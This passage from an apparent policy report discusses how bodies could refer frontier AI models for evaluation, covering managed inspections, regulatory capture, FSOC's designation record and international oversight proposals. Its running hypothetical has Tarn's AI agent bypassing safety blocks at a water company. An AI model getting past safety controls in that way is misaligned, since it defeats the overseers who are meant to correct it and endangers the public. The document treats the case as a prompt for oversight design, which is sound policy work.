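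### Trade secrets and managed access

Members will accept a permissive voting rule more readily if an inspection does not expose everything the inspected party owns. The chemical weapons treaty addresses this through managed access, under which the inspected state cannot keep inspectors out of the site but can negotiate what they see inside. Asada lists permitted measures that include removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings at random. A state that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is unrelated to the suspected violation. According to The Trench, inspectors also keep the right to interview any staff member, which may help them learn about the rooms they could not enter.

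Some of this would suit AI well. Evaluators could query Tarn's agent on a supervised computer without taking a copy of the weights, and Tarn could hide its customers' names. If Tarn refused to reveal part of its training method, it would have to offer another way to answer the evaluators' question. But logging off the computers would defeat most of the inspection's purpose, because the evaluators are there to examine the developer's computers.

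Random selection works badly for rare events. Suppose the agent has completed 1,000 sessions at the water company, two of which contain a bypassed block, and Tarn lets the evaluators pick 100 sessions at random to read. They have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one bypass. They would be much more likely to find the bypasses if they asked for the sessions on the two dates the engineer reported, which is a good reason for a referral to include specific facts.

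Timing is the other difficulty. The chemical weapons inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the inspected state can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours while the two sides negotiate its boundary. Asada notes that this five-day delay may not matter much, because traces of chemical weapons production are very hard to remove. While they wait, inspectors can take soil and air samples outside the perimeter and record the vehicles that leave.

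Tarn could delete its logs in seconds, so an AI law would need to protect the evidence before the parties argue about access. For example, it could require the developer to preserve its logs and a copy of the model from the moment it learns of a referral. It would be safer still to have an outside party routinely store tamper-proof copies of the logs, so that preservation did not depend on a developer that had just learned it was under suspicion.

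## Capture of a referring body and safeguards against it

Recusal or a low voting threshold can limit the influence of a few members who favour a developer, but neither helps much if the developer has won over most members. Developers have good reason to try. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* points out that an industry has much more at stake in a regulator's decisions than the public does, so it spends more on influencing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

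### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by getting the state to keep competitors out. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set on trucks, which competed with railways. On this theory, researchers can infer a rule's real purpose by looking at who gains from it.

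But almost every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should show:

1. a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account definite enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
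2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The test depends only on the industry's intent, so it also covers officials who have simply spent years hearing about risk mainly from developers. Stigler worried about rules that protect established firms. Carpenter and Moss say recent complaints are mostly about "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules or enforcement weakened. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. A body that spares Tarn but refers dangerous models from other developers may be only weakly captured, and abolishing it would make things worse.

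Applying the test to Tarn first requires a definition of the public interest, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statute. Suppose the law tells the body to refer any model that has bypassed a safety control. Over five years, the body has referred 60% of the smaller firms whose models did so, but none of five similar Tarn models. If it treated Tarn like the others, the chance of it referring none of the five would be 0.4^5, or about 1%, so the lack of referrals is good evidence of a shift. With only two Tarn cases, the chance would be 16%, and the evidence would be weak. Capture is therefore very hard to detect in a body that rarely acts, such as the EU's scientific panel.

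Even the 1% figure does not show that Tarn caused the difference. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter of the same book, warns that decisions can match an industry's wishes for other reasons, such as an overlap between its interests and the public's. Proving that Tarn caused it would require evidence such as emails in which Tarn offered members jobs.

Without such evidence, the explanation may be something other than capture. A member who owns Tarn shares may still vote honestly, and members who find the evidence too thin may just disagree with their colleagues. An elected government that openly tells the body to concentrate on biological weapons and ignore office software is exercising political control, and voters can punish it. This becomes capture if Tarn's lobbying produced the instruction and the public is worse off. A government can also capture an international body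 by steering referrals away from its own companies. Carpenter and Moss's test still applies in that case, because they allow for interests other than the regulated industry.

### Ways into a referring body

The most direct way to influence a referring body's vote is to choose its members. A government friendly to Tarn could appoint experts who sincerely believe that people exaggerate the dangers of AI. Nobody would have to bribe or instruct them, and outsiders would struggle to prove that they were appointed for their views.

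Developers can also hire officials. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cédric O, a former high-level French official, joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The hope of such a job can influence members of a referring body while they are still serving. One expert interviewed for the paper expected this to get worse, because few credible leaders on AI policy both lack ties to industry and would refuse an industry job after government.

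Dependence on developers' information is harder to avoid. If Tarn supplies the only logs, the body sees only what Tarn chose to record and release. Research can be slanted too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of a prominent AI policy paper's seventeen authors had commercial ties that the paper did not disclose, and that one was Meta's vice president of AI research. Members who read that paper would not have known to allow for those interests.

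The threat of costly lawsuits can discourage a body from referring some developers. Suppose a referring body has a budget of $5 million and expects to spend $1 million on a lawsuit whenever it refers Tarn, but expects no lawsuit when it refers a start-up. It has a financial reason not to refer Tarn, even if it would win every case. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) lists the threat of judicial review among the ways industries influence regulation in their favor.

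AI's opponents can also put pressure on a referring body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose livelihoods AI may threaten, could try to sway a central regulator. These groups would probably want more referrals, so safeguards should cover lobbying for more referrals as well as for fewer.

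### Research on capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, about what the industry wanted and how it tried to get it. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, such as arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race. They named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9.

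Most of the experts worried about weak or absent rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most also thought that American policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured, which counts against looser accusations of capture, although there was little American regulation to capture in early 2024. The experts also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, which shows how hard it is to agree on what the public interest is.

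Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers checked each article independently, then discussed their differences and counted 249 instances. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in ten articles, with six cases in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

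These numbers are a poor guide to how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure its extent. The results vary greatly with the sample, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection compiled by researchers but in only 3% of the 75 taken from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The coding also required a lot of judgement, and the two readers did not at first agree on any mechanism in 35 of the 100 articles. One of the most frequent mechanisms was companies disregarding existing law. Breaking copyright law, for example, may do serious harm, but it is capture only if the company also influenced the people who should have stopped it.

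Both studies give good evidence of how developers try to influence policy, but neither shows that these efforts changed a particular decision, which is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Finance has a longer record to examine.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, two years after the government rescued the insurer AIG. If FSOC finds that a nonbank financial company's distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability, it can place the company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. This is much like a referral, except that the Federal Reserve has to act on it.

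FSOC has ten voting seats, nine for the heads of federal agencies and one for an independent member with insurance expertise. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), a designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. When every seat is filled, that means seven votes, so any four members can block a designation. The Treasury Secretary can also block one alone. Removing a designation takes the same majority.

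FSOC has designated four companies on these grounds, and none is still on the list:

| Company | Added | Removed | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

FSOC designated MetLife by nine votes to one, with Roy Woodall, who held the seat for insurance expertise, dissenting. MetLife sued, and a federal district judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down the designation. FSOC had said in its 2012 guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and considered only what would follow. Collyer also faulted FSOC for predicting damage to other firms without estimating their losses, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.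 The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on these points.

GE Capital had meanwhile cut its assets by more than half, and FSOC released it while Barack Obama was still president. The vote to release AIG the next year was closer, at six to three. Jay Clayton, who then headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and now heads the administration's AI task force, was recused. AIG's release depended on leaving him out of the count, because six votes are two-thirds of nine but not of ten.

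FSOC has kept rewriting its guidance, though it has not designated any company for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. In 2019, under President Trump, it committed to addressing risky activities across the market before designating individual companies, estimating a company's likelihood of distress, and weighing costs against benefits. It dropped these requirements in 2023, under President Biden. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of them, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). It was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

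The cost-benefit test could matter most. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would cut the chance of failure by a fifth. Designation is worth $1 billion a year if the chance of failure without it is 1% a year, but only $100 million if the chance is 0.1%. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so whoever picks the number largely decides the case. A test like this would suit AI referrals even less, because an authority uses the evaluation to find out the probability.

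The proposal also includes an "off-ramp", in which FSOC would tell a company or its regulators how to deal with a threat and give them time to do it (ABA Banking Journal, *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability*, 2026). This makes sense for a company with too much debt, but it would let Tarn avoid an evaluation by fixing the two bypasses the engineer saw, when the evaluation might have found others.

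### Why the list is empty

Capture may explain this result, since the industry wanted it and worked for it. The Joint Trades Coalition (2026), a group of trade associations, commented on the proposal in May 2026, and trade groups had already written to the Treasury about the guidance in July 2025. In *Congress Takes Up FSOC Reform* (2026), the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, backed a bill to make designation a last resort. It also applauded the March proposal when it came out, in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

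This is evidence of action and intent, but it does not show that public lobbying caused a policy the government already favoured. The administration's proposal closely follows its own 2019 guidance. The public interest is also in dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by ABA Banking Journal, wants to address risks across whole markets before singling out firms, which is a respectable position even if it suits the firms. Under the statute, FSOC "may" designate a company but does not have to, so an empty list is not by itself a breach.

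MetLife was removed for legal reasons, and GE Capital was released mostly because it had retreated from finance. The guidance is best explained by changes of policy, because it has changed with the presidency while the industry's interests stayed much the same. A change of policy probably also contributed to the release of AIG and Prudential. But AIG had also shrunk a great deal since its rescue, and Janet Yellen, whom Obama had chosen to head the Federal Reserve, voted to release it.

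None of this fully explains why the Biden administration designated no companies, and the public record does not settle the question. The administration changed the guidance only in November 2023, which left little time for a slow procedure. Officials may also have feared another defeat in court. If so, the MetLife judgment protected companies that never had to sue, because the threat of a lawsuit was enough to influence officials.

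Every FSOC designation needs a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury Secretary's vote. A president who dislikes the designation power can therefore suspend it by choosing a Secretary who agrees, without Congress repealing it. An AI law could copy the two-thirds majority without requiring any particular official's vote.

### Choosing and paying the members

When members are recused, the number of votes required should fall to match, and the AIG vote shows why the law should make this explicit. FSOC's statute counts members "then serving" but leaves unclear whether that includes a recused member. If the law requires a particular official's vote, it should also provide a substitute for when that official is recused. The main drawback of recusal is lost expertise, because the members with the closest ties to Tarn may understand its agent best.

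Fixed, staggered terms stop a new government from replacing every member at once, but if the terms are too short, it can still appoint a majority. If a nine-member body has six-year terms and three seats fall vacant every two years, a government in office for four years can fill six seats. If the terms last nine years and one seat falls vacant each year, the same government can fill only four, one short of a majority. If terms are also non-renewable, members do not need to please whoever might reappoint them.

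Fixed terms protect members only if nobody can dismiss them early. In April 2025 President Trump removed two of the three board members of the National Credit Union Administration before their terms ended, leaving only Kyle Hauptman, who represents the agency on the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Long terms also suit AI less well than banking, because an expert on the models of 2026 may know little about those of 2035.

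Splitting appointments among several appointers forces Tarn, or a government that favours it, to win over more than one of them. This slows appointments, and each appointer may send its own loyalist. Drawing members by lot from an approved pool makes it harder to know whom to influence. The World Trade Organization's appeals court assigned three of its seven members to each case using a rotation designed to be unpredictable.

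How well a lottery prevents capture depends on the pool. Suppose nine members are drawn from 60 experts for each case. If ten of the 60 favour Tarn, they will hold a majority in about 0.4% of draws. If 20 do, the figure rises to 13%. A lottery protects well against a small faction, but not against a bias that most of the pool shares. It may also leave out the one person who understands the system.

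Independent funding, for example from a levy on developers, prevents a legislature from cutting off the body's money through the annual budget. FSOC is funded by a levy on large financial companies and approves its own budget, which *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) puts at $9.3 million for 2027. Despite this funding, no company stayed on the list, because the people in charge did not want to use the power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator funded by the Federal Reserve, had the same weakness. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next instalment. Independent funding also gives elected politicians less control over a body that is wasting money, and a levy makes the body depend on the developers who pay it.

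### Reasons and deadlines

Publishing the reasons for each decision lets outsiders compare cases, which they must do to detect a shift in a developer's favour. If the body refers a start-up over one bypassed block but does not refer Tarn over two, it has to explain the difference. Published dissents also help because they show whether members disagreed about the evidence or about the law.

Developers can also use published reasons to challenge a referral. MetLife won its case partly because FSOC had put its method in writing and then departed from it. That result was fair, but it may lead a cautious body to write vaguely. Publishing some reasons would also reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to misuse a model, so the body could publish a summary and give the full version to a court or a legislative committee.

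An authority that must answer by a deadline cannot simply ignore a referral. In Britain, approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can similarly recommend stricter rules to other financial regulators, which must adopt them or explain in writing within 90 days why they have not.

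Draft recommendations from the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) seem to have helped break a deadlock at the SEC. In August 2012 the SEC's chair lacked the votes for stricter rules on money market funds, a popular alternative to bank deposits. FSOC published its draft that November, and the SEC took the subject up again. It adopted new rules in 2014, before FSOC had made its recommendations final. Changes in the SEC's membership may also have mattered, but the prospect of having to explain a refusal in public probably made delay less attractive.

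A busy authority can still meet a deadline with a reply that has no substance. For AI, the law could automatically start a first, limited evaluation if the authority misses the deadline or gives no reasons. The authority would then need enough staff to answer referrals properly, or weak referrals would trigger evaluations by default.

### Minority referral and court review

If a minority of a referring body can refer a system, a developer has to win over nearly all the members to be sure of avoiding referral. Germany's constitution lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the country's parliament, require it to set up a committee of inquiry, so the governing majority cannot prevent an inquiry into its own conduct. Opposition parties also use these inquiries to embarrass the government, and a minority of a referring body could likewise harass a developer it disliked. That risk is smaller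 if anything beyond a short evaluation needs a majority.

Court review lets an outsider correct a body that has broken the law. In FSOC's case, it has only checked decisions to designate a company. MetLife could challenge its designation, but the statute gave people who might suffer from a financial crisis no way to challenge the release of AIG. American courts are also generally reluctant to review an agency's decision not to act. A body that can lose in court only when it acts will tend to act less. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter list review of agency inaction as a possible safeguard.

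For AI, the law could let the referring body ask a court to review a refusal to evaluate, which would avoid many lawsuits from the public. Judges would need to decide only whether the authority had considered the evidence and given a rational answer, not whether Tarn's agent was dangerous. Court review would still be slow. MetLife waited 15 months for its judgment, and Tarn might replace its model twice in that time. Courts could hear a developer's objections after an evaluation has started, with an urgent hearing for any step that would do lasting damage, such as copying the weights.

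### Who is left to serve?

Strict independence rules can exclude the best experts, who often have ties to industry, as Zenner noted when writing about the EU's panel. *Regulatory capture and quality* makes a related argument with a formal model in which an industry produces useful information partly to gain influence. If nothing could sway the regulator, the industry would have less reason to produce that information, so complete immunity from influence is not generally the best policy. The argument is weaker where the law can compel developers to hand over what they know, as EU law can, although an order to produce documents will not make an engineer volunteer that a test is badly designed.

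Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, try to balance expertise with legitimacy by giving different people different tasks. They propose that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the panel's main report. Current employees of companies and governments could not join, nor could consultants who earn significant sums from them, but former employees could. The UN Secretary-General would propose the experts, and a council of 40 member states would approve them.

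People with industry ties would instead take part through working groups and a separate industry council. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three of them, too few to outvote the rest. The industry council would comment on drafts and could add footnotes if its members agreed unanimously. Any government on the 40-state council could add a dissenting footnote, and two-thirds of those governments could change the text. Morse and colleagues accept this because governments are more likely to use a report they have approved, but it would also let 27 governments rewrite a finding that embarrassed them.

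That design suits a report better than a referral, because a report can record a disagreement in a footnote, while a vote on whether to evaluate Tarn's agent must end in yes or no. A referring body could therefore adopt the division of tasks without the governments' power to amend. Engineers with industry ties could explain the logs and answer questions, but only members without such ties would vote.

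The voters would still depend on explanations that they might not be able to check. Hearing separately from an engineer at Tarn and one at a competitor would help, because the competitor would have a strong incentive to point out what Tarn's engineer left out. It would help less if both called the bypasses harmless, since no developer wants evaluations to become routine.

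## Proposals for an international body that could order AI evaluations

No international body has the authority to order evaluations of frontier models from all developers. The European Commission can order them only under EU law, and the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates have no mandate over AI. Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to establish this authority. Their proposals can be compared on five questions: who may refer a system, how many votes a referral takes, who evaluates, what the developer and its government must allow, and what happens if they refuse.

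### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at the UN in New York. It asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

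Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the statement remains open to others. The United States and China did not join (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Britain and France were also missing at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The signatories therefore include some large markets but no country that is home to a leading developer.

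The text does not specify who could refer a model, how many votes a referral would take, or what would happen to a developer that refused. It calls for evaluators to have "sufficient access" but does not oblige anyone to grant it. These omissions are unsurprising in a page that leaders as different as Canada's and Kazakhstan's could all sign. The leaders ask only that UN members explore the idea.

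Under the only trigger in the text, states would meet once a model crossed a capability threshold, but finding out whether it had would require an evaluation. The mandatory tests in the first request could provide the measurement. If the developer ran those tests itself, it would in effect decide whether governments met to discuss its model. The text also does not say that the meeting could order anything further.

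Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison implies stronger powers than the proposal's text does. The IAEA sends its own inspectors, whereas an institution could "enable verification" just by publishing methods for others to use.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement will take years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Spielkamp wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking, and to punish violations with prison for executives and fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker than a treaty, but hacking laws apply once somebody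 has broken into a computer, and a conviction doesn't reveal what else a model can do. This approach would also leave oversight of American developers mostly to the American government, which has conflicts of interest.

### A halt led by the United States and China

A much more detailed proposal would put the two absent powers in charge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers can do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

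Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Tarn's agent took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, 40 times the limit, so Tarn could not have trained it and nobody would have needed to refer it. But the agreement would let people keep using existing AI. If Tarn had finished the agent before the agreement took effect, the training limits would not lead anyone to test it.

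Inspectors would mostly examine computers and people instead of models. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Governments would search for hidden chips using challenge inspections, supply-chain records, power consumption data, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would also interview researchers, because the agreement would restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues regret this restriction but think the compute limit would fail without it. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers would be able to train the equivalent of Tarn's agent within the limit after a little over three years.

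Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other powerful states could join later. With only two members, a majority means both. Requiring a majority to start an inspection would therefore let each government block inspections of its own companies, while requiring a majority to stop one would let either government inspect the other whenever it liked. No voting threshold avoids both problems, but the proposal eases them by supporting each government's own efforts to verify compliance, so that neither would depend on the council for all its information.

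Rival governments have accepted inspections that require no vote. New START, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year without alleging a breach, and they made more than 300 in total. With a quota like this, governments don't have to make the accusation that has discouraged them from requesting challenge inspections, but a quota can't keep a reluctant government in the system. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

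If a country refused to comply, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI development in other ways. These threats would work much better on a small state than on either founder, the United States or China. Each founder would refrain from resuming development mainly because it knew the other would then resume too.

The two governments would have good reason to check each other but less reason to protect everyone else. If both wanted more powerful models, they could raise the thresholds together, and a country without a seat could object but not stop them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

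### Audits overseen by safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let frontier development continue under supervision. A developer whose model passed a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

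Training a model with more than a set amount of compute would trigger an audit, so nobody would have to refer the model. But compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability, and experts disagree about where to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of those proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. This would create a new conflict of interest, because the governments that owned the laboratory would also have to judge whether its models were safe.

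An international body should need stronger evidence to pause development than to ask questions, and evaluations do not always provide it. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change to a prompt can significantly alter a model's score. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that failure and success in a test are not equally informative. A model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but a correct answer does not necessarily mean the model would help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends designing tests whose results would clearly justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe.

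The burden of proof largely determines what a developer gains by refusing access. If the authorities must prove danger, Tarn benefits from withholding its logs, whereas having to prove safety would give it a reason to invite the evaluators in, because missing evidence would then count against it. But no test can prove a model completely safe, so a network that wanted to harm Tarn could always reject its proof as insufficient. Placing the burden on developers therefore works best for access. A developer that refuses to let evaluators in could lose permission to continue, but the network would still need positive evidence of danger to pause one that had cooperated.

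### An agency that checks governments

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that each country supervise its own developers through measures such as risk assessments before large training runs, reports on data centres and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems, and could eventually trial inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would put pressure on countries that stayed out by barring any country without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips.

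Tarn's home regulator would then be mainly responsible for testing its agent. Governments would find that easier to accept than a foreign body with the right to test their companies' models. But it would help the water company less if the home regulator didn't want to investigate. Withdrawing a whole country's certification would be a drastic response to one neglected case, so the agency would probably wait until it had seen several.

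Cutting off chips is a serious threat because few companies make the equipment. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. But the threat works best on countries that have to import chips, and American companies design most of the leading ones. Among the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call, the Netherlands could apply the most pressure, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But existing machines would run for years after the Dutch stopped selling new ones, and the United States could retaliate by withholding American parts that ASML needs.

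China is hard to threaten with losing access to chips because American export controls already deny it the best ones. To give China an incentive, certification would have to restore that access, and the United States would be reluctant to agree.

Belfield warned that the case for these institutions would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, and that has partly happened. But developers still need large numbers of chips to serve their customers, so losing access to them would hurt even a developer that trains its models efficiently.

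### Could the UN's scientific panel make referrals?

The UN already has an expert panel that might recognise a dangerous system. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Their main task is to summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they cannot tell governments what to do.

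The panel's first thematic brief was published on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), it covered AI safety and the risks of losing human control. Secretary-General António Guterres sees the panel as a source of evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and has encouraged frontier laboratories to engage with it (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)).

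The brief did not require any authority to act. The panel cannot compel developers to hand over records, so it depends on what they publish or volunteer.

Other authorities could still agree to treat the panel's findings as referrals. A national law could require that when the panel reports a specific danger in a named model, the regulator decides within 30 days whether to evaluate the model and publishes its reasons. The EU could act on such a finding without a new law. The panel's limit on members of the same nationality would also restrict American and Chinese influence over referrals, since the two countries' nationals can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them.

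The panel is less well suited to the work itself, because its members review research, whereas a referral of Tarn's agent would rest on two unpublished log entries. If the panel's findings could trigger evaluations, governments and developers would also lobby much harder over who sat on it, which could damage its scientific work. The United States voted against appointing the members even though they have almost no power. A separate referral committee, with its own members and a right to see confidential evidence, would avoid both problems, but governments would have to negotiate a new mandate for it.

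### The Manchester Compact and the national institutes

Britain hopes to reach the United States and China through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four principles (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

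Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Experts inside Tarn might have noticed the first bypassed block before the water company's engineer did. But the principles do not specify whether such experts could refer Tarn to anyone, how governments would vote on a referral, or what would happen if Tarn made the experts leave.

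The G20 has no inspectors, and it works by consensus, so any member could block the compact or insist on weakening it. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The Manchester summit is not until 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

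National AI institutes can cooperate sooner. In 2024, Belfield listed eleven participants in their international network, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's AI Office, but not China. Britain's institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain and Norway agreed in November to share methods for testing models, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal obligations.

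In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) prefers such networks to a central body because they can respond to the speed of AI development. Institutes can start work without a treaty. If Australia's institute found signs of danger in an American model, it could ask Britain's institute for help the same day, but neither could make the developer cooperate. The American testing centre is closer to the developers but has only about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press.

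France has tried appealing to the companies directly. On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, backed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. It also notes that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, but American developers have at least signed the call, whereas they could not sign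 a treaty on their government's behalf.

| Proposal | What starts an examination | Who examines | Pressure on those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Not specified | Independent evaluators | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^22 operations, or suspicion of hidden chips | Coalition inspectors, alongside American and Chinese checks | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption |
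| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold | Auditors overseen by safety institutes | Possible pause in development |
| Belfield | National rules that an agency monitors | Mainly national institutes and independent testers | No imports of advanced chips |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Independent experts | Not yet settled |

### Include the leading powers, or start without them?

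The main disagreement is over whether a new body should include the United States and China from the start. They would probably demand a way to block evaluations of their own developers as a condition of joining. A coalition without them could adopt better voting rules, but most of the models and records it needed to examine would be outside its members' territory.

Scher and colleagues favor inclusion, arguing that a halt fails if any leading country stays out. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The argument is strong for a halt but weaker for evaluations, because evaluating even a single model can do good. Testing Tarn's agent would protect the water company's customers even if nobody tested a Chinese competitor's agent.

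A better argument for inclusion is that a developer's government can keep foreign evaluators away from the developer's logs, weights and staff. A coalition might never learn that an unreleased model existed.

Supporters of a coalition reply that membership does not guarantee access either. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have used the veto to end inquiries that threatened them or their allies. A body that includes the United States but cannot examine an American model without U.S. consent might add little to the current voluntary system. Governments might also cite it as a reason not to create anything stronger.

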